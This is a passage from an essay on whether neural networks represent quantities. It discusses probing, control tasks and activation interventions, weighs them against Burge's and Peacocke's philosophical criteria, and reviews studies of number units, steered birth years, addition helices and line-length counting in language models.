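The two larger scores for part of speech are almost the same, but the network with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly any set of labels, so its success shows much less about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe guess the part of speech.

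Researchers disagree about how to interpret these scores. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through its prompt scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the study, although other evidence suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The objection seems right, because a state that identifies the word already contains what a probe needs to look up any label, including a random one.

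*Refit the Probe* (2026) still uses control tasks. It reports probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) that were right at least 99.97 percent of the time, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50 percent. This is good evidence that the real probes weren't memorising. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that a state "genuinely encodes the target property". If we gave hundreds of poles random sizes, a probe with two weights and a constant could not memorise them, so its selectivity would be high even though the probe itself was doing the adding.

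A more useful control for quantities is to hold a likely proxy fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether copying a state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do quite well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, so that these probes could learn which positions succeeded most often but nothing else. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

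*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to do this, by measuring only the information that a state adds to a baseline. For Gurnee and Tegmark's map, the baseline could be the country's name. If the model had only country features, its activations would predict latitude no better than the name does. If the activations also predicted that Lille is north of Marseille, they would have to contain more than country features. A further control would be to give every country a random latitude. If the model had only country features, a probe should learn the scrambled map as easily as the real one.

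### Changing the activations

We can test whether a network adds the two logarithms by changing one of them in a causal intervention, in which a researcher alters activations during processing and observes the effect on the output. Suppose the network chooses a ladder to match the pole. For a 1-metre pole at 10 metres, the researcher leaves the logarithm of the ratio at −3.32 but raises that of the distance from 3.32 to 4.32, so the sum goes from 0 to 1. If the network combines the two numbers when it chooses a ladder, it should now choose the one for a 2-metre pole. If its choice doesn't change, the probe found a size that the network wasn't using for this task.

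If the choice does change, some later part of the network probably combines the quantities needed to calculate the size. This doesn't show that the network had already calculated the size at the layer where the researcher trained the probe. That layer may have contained only the separate quantities.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights resembled those of a probe, and found several that were sensitive to places or dates. They then gave the smallest Llama-2 model sentences about a famous song, film and book, each ending "was written in 19", and held one time neuron at various values. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted for all three works. So the neuron can affect the model's predictions about dates, which a probe could not have shown.

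They also set some neurons to zero and listed the predictions that worsened most. The results make it less clear what the neurons track. For one space neuron, all ten of the worst-affected passages were about climate or temperature. A model could use latitude to predict climate, but the neuron might instead track climate itself, which varies with latitude. For one time neuron, nine of the ten worst-affected predictions were words in the titles of songs or albums. Information about the year might help the model predict the right title, but zeroing a neuron that tracks popular music of the 1990s would have a similar effect. One could test which it tracks by checking whether zeroing it also changes the model's predictions of the dates of battles and elections from the same decade.

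Pohl and colleagues explain why it takes an intervention to establish functionality. Activity can spill over from one brain area into another that plays no part in the task, where it may then predict both the stimulus and the response. But an intervention can also change behaviour for irrelevant reasons, because damaging a network usually makes it worse at something. An intervention is more informative if the researcher predicts a particular change, such as the choice of the 2-metre ladder, and then finds it.

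For Burge, a system can use a state that is sensitive to a quantity without representing that quantity. He denies, for example, that a water pump represents the water level. Suppose a float switches the pump on. If someone lifts the float by hand, the pump runs just as it would if the water were high, so the pump uses the float's position, which is sensitive to the level.

### Adding the possibility of error

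*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that many philosophers have tried to explain representation in terms of carrying information, and that this makes sense of researchers' interest in probes. If representing is a matter of carrying information, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. But the paper also notes that, in Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is the case only if it is the case. A theory that equated representing with carrying information in this sense would leave no room for misrepresentation. Other notions of information avoid this problem.

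In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for judging whether part of a language model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Probes help test the first criterion and interventions help test the second, so a successful probe is not enough to establish representation.

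The ladder example suggests a way to test for misrepresentation. Suppose a dip in the ground hides part of the distance to a 2-metre pole 20 metres away, and the network's distance unit takes the value for 10 metres. The sum is then 0, as it would be for a 1-metre pole, and the network chooses a ladder that is too short. If resetting the distance unit to the correct value makes the network choose the right ladder, the error in distance explains the wrong choice. Burge thinks psychologists explain a person's misperception of the pole in a similar way.

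*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of Harding's proposal. One is that her criteria apply relative to a task, so the same activations might represent size when the network chooses a ladder but not when it estimates a shadow. The paper argues that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. The objection has some force, because one estimate of height that served many actions would explain more than a separate estimate for each. But Harding's approach keeps researchers from claiming more than they have tested, which is an advantage because a network that uses a state to choose ladders may not use it for anything else.

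The paper also rejects Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible. She follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in thinking that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone. This is true, since a mistaken distance leads to the wrong ladder only if the network uses that distance. But this doesn't justify dropping the requirement. Without it, the criteria would be only information and use, and the water pump has both.

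The pump might even meet Harding's third criterion. If its float sticks in the raised position, the pump runs when the water is low, and freeing the float corrects the problem. Someone could call this misrepresentation, just as people call a broken thermometer wrong. Burge would object that the stuck float already explains the failure, so calling it a misrepresentation adds nothing. He would have to show that the same isn't true of the network and its ladder.

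### Information, usability and use

Disputes about probes sometimes come from using one word for different things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representations:

| Level | What counts as a representation | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any inner state that depends statistically on something in the world | Any method that finds the dependence |
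| 2. Usable | A state with information relevant to the system's goals, in a form the system could use | Usually a linear probe |
| 3. Used | A state that affects later processing or behaviour | Usually a causal intervention |

At Level 1, the image on the retina represents whatever object produced it, because a complicated enough calculation could identify the object. At Level 2, the image doesn't normally count, because the brain has to do a lot of processing before the object's identity is easy to extract. Baker and colleagues compare the image to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can use. The pair of logarithms is usable in this sense, but it represents size at Level 3 only if the network adds the two logarithms.

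Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. Level 3 would exclude a foreign phrase that someone has memorised but doesn't yet understand, though the memory may help her learn the language later. They also allow that the user of a state may be an outsider, such as a scientist who reads it. This describes a probe reasonably well, but it makes the probe like the surveyor with the shadow. The fact that a scientist can use a network's activations is not evidence that they represent anything for the network.

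The levels also handle error differently. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that reverse left and right. Her visual states carry just as much information as before, so at Level 1 there is no reason to call them mistaken when she reaches the wrong way. At Level 2, a state can be mistaken relative to a goal the researcher assumes, such as identifying faces. At Level 3, the researcher can trace a particular failure to the state that caused it. This is closer to what Burge wants, but the researcher still has to make assumptions about the system's goals to say what a state represents.

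In an informal poll at a conference in 2024, some researchers told Baker and colleagues that they think about representations at a higher level than they publish at, and nobody reported the reverse. So a reader who sees "the network represents distance" in a paper should check whether the researchers only trained a probe.

### What Burge and Peacocke would still ask

None of these tests was designed for Burge's or Peacocke's criteria, but some come close to parts of them:

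| Test | Requirement it approximates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on new inputs | Sensitivity, which both treat as less than representation | Whether the state represents anything |
| Control tasks | None directly, since they check the probe | Whether the probe does the network's work |
| Holding a proxy fixed | Peacocke's requirement that the magnitude itself explains the state | Proxies that nobody thought to fix |
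| Invariance of a state in the network | Burge's perceptual constancy | Whether the constancy is perceptual |
| Changing activations | Burge's requirement that a perceiver can use its perceptions | Whether accuracy has to be part of the explanation |

Invariance comes closest to Burge's constancy, but it measures only how steady a state is, and the state of the crab on the flat beach is just as steady at different distances. A high invariance score would support Burge's kind of claim but not establish it. A score of 0, like the ratio's, is stronger evidence that the state doesn't give size constancy.

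Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing an activation and observing the effects. Peacocke's causal requirement also concerns what causes the state, and to test that, a researcher has to change the pole rather than the activations. If she makes the pole taller while keeping its distance, width and brightness fixed, and the state changes, she has evidence that height helps to cause the state.

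Peacocke also says that perception presents a magnitude as one of a certain type, such as a length, and none of these tests checks for that. A probe that predicts metres doesn't show that the network uses units, because the researcher supplied the metres when she trained the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that their probes memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. This fits Peacocke's view that a system can represent a magnitude without units, but it doesn't show that the model treats the distance between two cities as a length. One could test this by changing the activations that seem to encode that distance, then asking the model whether a 500-kilometre cable would reach between them. If the answer changed as it should, the model would be comparing the distance with a length from another source, the question itself.

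The claim that language models represent time needs particular care because Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted dates, which are positions in a sequence, not durations. A model might associate one song with 1993 and another with 2003 without using the ten years between them. Peacocke's representational preservation requires states that change as time passes, but the model's activations for the songs don't have to. To test for such preservation, a researcher would have to follow a system's states for one event and see whether the system adjusted them as the event receded into the past, and whether it used the adjusted states.

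## What have experiments on trained networks found about quantities?

Researchers have found states that vary with quantities both in networks that label photographs and in networks that write text. Several of the most detailed studies are about number, such as the number of dots in a picture or characters in a line of text. Experimenters can control these quantities exactly, so they can more easily test whether a state follows the quantity itself, the numeral people write for it, or something else that usually varies with it.

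### Units that prefer a number

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) asked whether a network would respond to number without being trained to, as some neurons in monkeys do. The researchers trained an image network on about 1.2 million photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of thing, such as wolf spiders and tennis balls. It named the right kind for 49.9 percent of new photographs, where chance would be 0.1 percent. They then removed the part that does the naming and gave the rest of the network 336 pictures, each showing 1 to 30 dots or shapes.

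The pictures came in three sets. The first had dots of random sizes in random places. The second kept the total area and density of the dots constant as their number changed. The third had various shapes and kept constant the area enclosed by the boundary around the whole group. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation differed significantly with number but not between the sets. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6 percent) were number-selective. Each responded most to one number, such as 4, and less to numbers further away. Units that responded most to larger numbers also responded to a wider range of numbers, as Weber's law predicts.

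The researchers then trained a small second network to judge from these units' activations whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. When it was wrong, the units had responded to their preferred numbers slightly more weakly than usual.

These results are good evidence that the units are sensitive to number, and the three sets of pictures give some evidence of invariance to area and density. They don't show functionality, because the second network was a probe. The original network only had to sort photographs of things like spiders and tennis balls, and the experiment doesn't show that it used the number units to do so. A follow-up, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, doesn't show functionality either. It found that removing the units that responded most strongly to empty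 displays specifically impaired judgements of zero, but sorting photographs doesn't require such judgements.

The evidence from brains is better on this point. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a drug that silenced monkeys' number-sensitive neurons stopped the animals from responding to number. But they cite evidence that these neurons may follow number specifically only when the task requires it, and otherwise follow a mixture of quantities.

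A network's resemblance to people doesn't establish what it represents either. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave people and networks the same dot comparisons, using displays that let them measure the influence of features such as area and density. Their model's accuracy at judging number closely matched people's. But if people's judgements depend partly on area, a network that reproduces those judgements will depend partly on area too.

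### More pictures, fewer number units

Number-selective units also appear in networks without any useful training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights within the layers of AlexNet, an image network, destroying what it had learned. They still found units that responded most strongly to particular numbers.

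Such a unit can arise by accident more easily than one might expect. Suppose one signal in a network equals the number of dots and another equals the square root of that number. A unit that subtracts an eighth of the first signal from the second will have an activation of 1.5 for 4 dots, 2 for 16 dots and about 1.7 for 30 dots, so its preferred number is 16. The same would happen if both signals came from the brightness of the picture, as long as brightness grew with the number of dots.

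Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Nasr and colleagues found so many number units only because they used too few pictures, seven for each combination of number and set. When Zhang and Wu used 20, about 2 percent of the units passed the test, and with 80, none did. With seven pictures, 12.8 percent of the units in a network with random weights passed, more than in the trained network.

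Zhang and Wu conclude that the network had no number sense, but their result is better evidence about invariance than about sensitivity. To pass their test, a unit's responses had to differ significantly with number and not differ significantly between the sets. Using more pictures makes any real difference easier to detect, including a real sensitivity to number. About 1 percent of units would also pass the first part of the test by chance, however many pictures were used. So if no units pass both parts, the main reason must be that nearly all of them respond differently to the different sets, which the researchers couldn't detect with only seven pictures. The units' responses may well vary with number, but they also vary with the size, density or shape of the dots.

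Training a network on number does produce units that pass the stricter test. Zhang and Wu used 9,600 pictures to train a network of the same design to name the number of objects. It named the number correctly for 95.6 percent of new pictures of the same kind. About 60 percent of its units still counted as number-selective when the researchers used 100 pictures for each combination.

But this network's accuracy fell sharply, to 64.2 percent, when object sizes varied by 50 percent more than they had in training, although it remained good at recognising up to four objects. It might have learned a rule for combining area and other features that works only for familiar sizes, or it might estimate number directly but less precisely when the sizes are unfamiliar. The direction of its errors would help to show which. If its estimates were too high for large objects and too low for small ones, it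 would probably be relying on total area.

Other networks have the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) tested networks on a task from animal research that checks whether a learner can tell small quantities from large ones. Networks with designs suited to vision made the fewest errors, but even the strongest failed when the test conditions differed from those in training.

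As in the experiments on babies, no single control is enough. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a set of tests for models that take both pictures and text, keeps the total area of the objects fixed in one condition. A model could pass that condition by relying on the size of each object. Another condition rules this out by keeping each object the same size inside a boundary of roughly fixed length, but a model could still pass it by relying on density.

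### Testing for constancy

The trouble with unfamiliar sizes is related to perceptual constancy. When someone holds a page of dots closer to her eyes, the image of each dot gets larger but the number of dots stays the same. A system that perceives number therefore has to handle changes in image size, which Zhang and Wu's number-trained network does only partly.

One could test an image network for lightness constancy in a similar way. A grey card that reflects 40 percent of the light from a lamp supplying 100 units sends back 40 units, and so does a darker card that reflects 20 percent under a lamp supplying 200. The network would need to see each card surrounded by other objects under the same lamp, because pictures of the cards alone would be identical. If some state of the network differed between the two cards but stayed the same when a single card moved from one lamp to the other, that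 state would track the card's shade rather than the amount of light it sends back.

For size constancy, the pictures would show a 1-metre pole 10 metres away and a 2-metre pole 20 metres away, with enough of the ground in view to indicate the distance. Labelling both as poles wouldn't be enough, because the network could do that without any state that varies with height. In both tests, the experimenter would also have to change the state and check that the network's own output changed too.

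### When number and proportion conflict

If random networks also have number-selective units, it is unclear what training adds. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of AlexNet trained on photographs with one that had random weights. The two differed little by the usual measures. Number-selective units made up 5.7 percent of the final convolutional layer in the trained network and 7.7 percent in the random one. A classifier trained on each network's activations to choose the picture with more dots was right 85.4 percent of the time for the trained network and 84.5 percent for the random one.

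A harder task did separate the trained network from the random one. The pictures now contained black and white dots, and the classifier had to choose the picture with the higher *proportion* of white dots. In the difficult cases, that picture had fewer white dots. For example, 3 white dots out of 4 is a higher proportion than 6 out of 12. Young children tend to do no better than chance on problems like this and improve as they get older. The classifier was right 49.9 percent of the time with the random network, which is about chance, and 60.6 percent with the trained one.

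Cho and colleagues explain this by the angle between two directions. We can think of a network's activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Changing the number of dots moves the point roughly in one direction, and changing the proportion of white dots moves it in another. If the directions are at right angles, removing all the variation along the proportion direction leaves the number signal unchanged. If they are 30 degrees apart, it halves the number signal, because the fraction that remains is the sine of the angle. In all 12 network designs that Cho and colleagues tested, training on photographs increased the angle. It also reduced the overlap between the activations for different combinations of number and proportion.

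The researchers then altered the activations of trained networks to change the angle by up to 15 degrees. This had little effect on how accurately new probes could read number and proportion, but when the angle was smaller, removing one quantity impaired the reading of the other more. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence of specificity, since a probe can be equally accurate for two networks even though the quantities are much further apart in one of them.

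The researchers intervened on the networks' activations, but they measured the effects with decoders they had fitted themselves. The experiment therefore shows what someone could read from the networks, but it doesn't show what the networks do with number.

### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

It is easier to test whether a state is functional in a language model, because one can ask the model questions and see whether its answers change. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, did this with facts such as people's birth years and the populations and elevations of places. For each of six properties, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded a model's activations at the end of each name. They looked for the few directions in the activations that best predicted the number the model gave as its answer. In a Llama 2 model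 with 13 billion weights, seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The R² for elevation was much lower, at 0.43.

Heinzerling and Inui then pushed the activations along these directions. When they asked for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, the unaltered model correctly answered 1902. As they pushed harder along one direction, the answer became 1929, then 1957, 1964 and 1968, and eventually 2012. Pushing the other way gave 1882 and then 1880. For 100 people they hadn't used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the answer was 0.84. A rank correlation measures only whether the answers come in the right order, so three increasing pushes that gave 1903, 1904 and 2012 would have a correlation of 1.

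The sizes of the changes suggest that the direction for population doesn't correspond neatly to a number of people. The model gave the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, as 40,000. A small push raised this to 10 million, and stronger ones raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, where it stayed. Heinzerling and Inui point out that the last two figures are the populations of China and the Earth, which probably occur often in the training text. If the push simply increased an amount, a small one should give a slightly larger population. The model seems instead to jump between familiar numerals. The state may still change smoothly, with the jumps coming later, when the model turns it into words.

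The pushes also affected answers they weren't supposed to affect. In the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property the researchers meant to change and 0.53 for the others. In the larger model it was 0.85 and 0.58. Some of these side effects are reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later too. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one general direction, from small numbers to large ones, for many properties. In that case, the push would make Popper's birth year later only because it makes every number larger, and the direction would affect the model's answers without being specific to birth years.

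A further test would be to ask for the same quantity in different units. Suppose a push changes the model's answer for a town's elevation from 360 metres to 720 metres. If the push has doubled an amount, it should also change the answer in feet from about 1,180 to about 2,360. If it only makes the model choose a larger numeral, there is no reason to expect the two answers to agree. For birth years, one could ask the model whether Popper was born before Albert Einstein, who was born in 1879. A push that makes the model say that Popper was born in 1860 should also make it say that he was born before Einstein.

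### Adding on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied a task where the model has to use the numbers it is given. They tested three models, each with 6 to 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

They found that the models' activations for numbers resemble a helix, which is the shape of a spiral staircase. On a staircase with ten steps to each turn, step 27 is directly above step 17 and directly below step 37. So the position around the staircase gives the last digit, while the height gives a rough idea of the size. Kantamneni and Tegmark's full description combines one straight line with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For each circle, with period T, the number a has the coordinates

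cos(2πa / T), sin(2πa / T).

Together with a itself for the straight line, this makes nine coordinates.

This arrangement lets a model add numbers by adding angles, much as moving a clock's hand forward 3 hours from 11 brings it to 2. On the circle with period 10, each number is 36 degrees from the next, and on the circle with period 100, 3.6 degrees. To add 27 and 38:

| Circle | Angle for 27 | Angle for 38 | Total | Result |
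|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° after a full turn | Last digit is 5 |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | 65 |

The larger circle would be enough if the angles were exact. But 65 and 66 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for the other. On the smaller circle they are 36 degrees apart, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit.

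In GPT-J, each of the two numbers in an addition problem starts with its own helix. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another, then bring both helices to the final token of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the first two helices into the third, so their evidence that the model adds angles is indirect.

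They have better evidence that the model uses the helix. They ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced its activations for that number with a reconstruction of the original number's activations. The reconstruction kept only the nine helix coordinates. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the original answer. For comparison, they used the original activations in full, and also a standard statistical summary with nine dimensions:

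| Task | Full activations | Helix | Standard summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add another number | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Divide by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of what the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the shape's flexibility doesn't explain the result. For multiplication and division, the standard summary did better than the helix, which suggests that these tasks depend on other structure in the model's activations. The helix is therefore functional, but only some of the model's arithmetic seems to rely mainly on it.

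The helix seems closer to a numeral than to an amount. Circles with a period of 10 reflect how people write numbers, since ten plums are no more special than nine or eleven. GPT-J's activations also change abruptly at 100, where numerals get a third digit. Still, a state can represent a number in a way that reflects its numeral, as a person's thought of "65" probably does. The models also add these numbers, which takes more than recognising the numerals.

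A researcher could test whether the helix is connected to amounts of things by giving a model a text that mentions seven plums one after another, without a numeral, and asking how many there would be with eight more. If the model answers 15, the researcher could look for a helix state for 7 and replace it with the state for 9 from an ordinary sum. An answer of 17 would then suggest that the model uses the same kind of state for a collection and for a numeral.

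### A pattern without any model

A repeating pattern in a model's activations doesn't show by itself that the model has learned arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They also found them in something that does no arithmetic, a list of how often each numeral occurs in the training text. The list presumably has these patterns because people write round numbers more often than others.

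Fu and colleagues then trained several models of about 300 million weights on the same text and used probes to predict the last digit of each number. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100, the probes scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most large language models. Probes on an LSTM, an older design, and on the list of frequencies did no better than chance, even though the LSTM had a stronger pattern with period 10 than the transformer.

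To see how this can happen, suppose a unit's activation for a number below 100 is the sum of its two digits. Numbers with a higher last digit have a higher activation on average, so the averages follow a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. But an activation of 7 could come from 7, 16, 25, 34 or several other numbers, all with different last digits. Because the activation varies so much among numbers with the same last digit, a probe cannot reliably recover that digit from it.

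Fu and colleagues also replaced every numeral in the training text with a random one, keeping each numeral's overall frequency the same. The transformer still developed the pattern, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. So the frequencies alone can produce the pattern, while the states a probe can decode depend on how numerals appear with words and with each other.

These findings undermine any study that infers arithmetic from the pattern alone. They are less of a problem for Kantamneni and Tegmark, who also changed the activations and saw the answers change. But a similar pattern in two models is no longer a good reason to think they add in the same way.

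### How a model finds the end of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates with a quantity that appears nowhere in its input. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025. Old emails, computer code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model predicting the next token of such a text also has to predict the line breaks. A person can see that a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths.

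Take a text with a limit of 50 characters, where the current line has 42 so far and ends with the word "called". If the next word is "tin", it needs four more characters, including the space, and it fits. If the next word is "aluminum" followed by a full stop, it needs ten, which would make 52, so the model should predict a line break. Gurnee and colleagues found that it does this in four steps:

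1. **Counting the characters.** Attention heads in the first layer use the previous line break as a starting point. Together, they estimate the count from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters each, and adjust it when the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more accurate.
2. **Finding the width.** At each line break, the model counts the characters since the previous one in much the same way, which gives the width of the earlier lines.
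3. **Comparing the two.** Other attention heads respond most strongly when the count is slightly less than the width. Each is tuned to a different gap. One of them gives a similar output for 5 remaining characters and for 17, but the heads' combined output distinguishes all the gaps that matter.
4. **Checking the next word.** Later in the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to predict. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break instead.

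The third step works because the model stores the count as a position on a curve, not as a single number. As the count rises, the activations move along this curve, which twists through about six dimensions. An attention head compares two states by multiplying their matching parts and adding up the results. If the count and the width are directions on a circle, the result is largest when the directions match, so a head can detect a gap of eight characters by first rotating the count forward by eight. This wouldn't work with single numbers. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and the result would keep growing as the count rose, even past the width.

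A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model stores the count along a straight line. They say their early attempts at probing went badly because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the position in the line and the line's width. They made progress only after tracing which parts of the network affected the prediction.

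The count does well on all four of Pohl and colleagues' dimensions. The high R² shows sensitivity. Removing the part of the activations that holds the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, which is evidence of specificity. Replacing the state for 42 characters with the average state for another count could change whether the model predicted a line break, so the state is functional. The model also adapted to widths from 15 to 150 characters.

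Invariance is less certain, because the estimate starts from the number of tokens. If the model relied on that number alone, it would treat ten long tokens and ten short ones as the same length. It does adjust for token length, but probes for the exact character count were still typically off by about five characters. Someone could measure how much the estimate still depends on the number of tokens by comparing 42-character lines with very different numbers of tokens.

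The last step also gives some evidence about the type of quantity. The model compares the space remaining in a line with the length of a word, so it treats the two as amounts of the same kind. It is harder to say whether that kind is number or length. In a fixed-width typeface, 42 characters always take up the same space, but in most printed books ten capital Ws are much wider than ten small i's. Text wrapped to fit such a page would show whether the model can track the printed width of a line or only the number of characters.

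### A misleading pair of symbols

Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to make the count go wrong. In a format programmers use to record changes to a file, the symbols "@@" can mark a sensible place to restart the count. Some of the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to these symbols instead. Putting "@@" into the sentence about aluminium, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

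The researchers tried 180 other pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs had a large effect, and most of these also come from computer code. In general, the more a pair drew the attention heads away from the line break, the more it changed the prediction, so the change wasn't just a general effect of strange symbols.

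The same symbols also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. Its answers suggested that it was measuring one piece from the "@@" instead of from the beginning. This is the best evidence in the study that the model has a count that can be wrong, because a single mistake about length seems to explain failures in two different tasks, as a mistaken estimate of a pole's height could.

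A sceptic could answer that the attention heads attended to the wrong token, and that this explains both failures without a mistaken count. To test this, researchers could first check whether the state after "called" changes from the one for 42 characters to the one for the smaller number of characters since the "@@". They could then restore only the state for 42, leaving the symbols and the attention heads unchanged. If the model predicted the line break again, this would show that the mistaken count had stopped it from doing so.

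## Do Burge's and Peacocke's criteria apply to artificial systems at all?

Burge and Peacocke developed their criteria for people and other animals, and there is little direct evidence of what either thinks about modern machines. In the interview credited to Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, Burge mentions computers only as tools that helped scientists study perception. His remarks about the water pump show only that he denies representation to some simple machines. Peacocke's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 1986 paper on explanation in computational psychology and a 1994 paper on content and computation, but none of his ten books has a title about artificial intelligence. To apply their criteria to a robot or a language model, we have to work out which parts of them depend on facts about living things.

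### Needs and tasks

Gross explains that, for Burge, what an animal does to meet its needs limits what its perceptions can be about. Burge's examples in the interview are eating, mating and navigating. Biologists can explain these activities in terms of ordinary things such as food and obstacles, even in animals that represent nothing. Burge expects an animal that does represent something to represent the same sorts of things, so odd candidates such as the pattern of light on the retina are unlikely.

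A warehouse robot has no biological needs, but its task requires it to stop before it hits a shelf. Its success depends on the gap between itself and the shelf, not on a contrived quantity that equals the gap on some days and twice the gap on others. So the robot's task can rule out odd candidates for what it represents, much as an animal's needs do. Baker and colleagues take a similarly broad view and count any system with basic goals and actions as an agent, including a rat and an autonomous car.

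A critic could object that the task belongs to the robot's owners. If the robot crashes, they lose money, whereas a bird that flies into a tree may die. According to Vicente, Burge thinks the standard of accurate representation applies to a perceptual system regardless of anyone's attitude to it. But the robot is supposed to avoid shelves only because someone wants it to.

But Burge uses needs to help settle what a state is about, not to explain why it can be accurate. The gap to the shelf explains why the robot succeeds or fails, regardless of who benefits. Burge also insists that a perception's accuracy is separate from its practical usefulness, so it would be odd for him to exclude the robot just because a crash does it no harm.

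A language model trained only on text is a harder case. It receives and predicts tokens before it represents anything, so by Burge's reasoning, tokens and their properties are the first candidates for what its states could come to represent. The character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks is such a property, unlike the height of a pole.

Burge would also ask whether explaining what the machine does requires the notion of accuracy. He argues in the interview that neural explanations can't replace psychological ones, because a description of neurons alone doesn't show how their activity relates to the environment. A list of a robot's activations likewise leaves out the shelf. Computer vision also helped shape the science Burge relies on. Springle cites the psychologist Gilchrist's observation that the emphasis on accuracy in machine vision brought perceptual constancy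 back to the foreground. If a theory of how to recover distances from images requires accuracy conditions when applied to an animal, Burge needs a reason why it doesn't when applied to a robot. He could say that engineers gave the robot its standard of accuracy, but this reason is weaker for states that developed during training without an engineer designing them.

### Lengths in view and lengths in print

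Peacocke requires that, in central cases, a magnitude itself helps to cause the perception of it. A robot with two cameras can meet this condition. A nearby box appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift is smaller when the box is further away. With cameras 10 centimetres apart and a particular lens, the rule might be:

distance in metres = 100 / shift in pixels

A shift of 50 pixels then means that the box is 2 metres away, and a shift of 25 pixels means 4 metres. The distance causes the shift, and the shift causes the robot's estimate. If someone knocks the cameras so that they are 12 centimetres apart, a box 2 metres away produces a shift of 60 pixels, and the robot will estimate that the box is about 1.67 metres away.

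A text-only language model has no cameras, but lengths still affect it indirectly. Someone measures a pole and writes that it is 10 metres tall, and the sentence ends up in the training text. If the pole had been taller, the text would have been different, and so would the model's weights. The pole's height is therefore one of the causes of the model's states, although the model doesn't perceive the pole.

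This causal chain also depends on someone's choice of unit. If people had defined the metre as twice as long, the pole would have been just as tall, but the text would have read "5 metres". Peacocke allows explanations that mention a standard, but he thinks they are possible only because a more basic explanation exists in terms of the magnitudes themselves.

A language model might overcome its dependence on units by learning to convert them. Suppose it is asked whether a 10-metre pole is taller than a 30-foot pole. A model that only compared the numerals would answer no. The correct answer is yes, because 10 metres is about 32.8 feet, and a model that could convert metres to feet would be able to give it.

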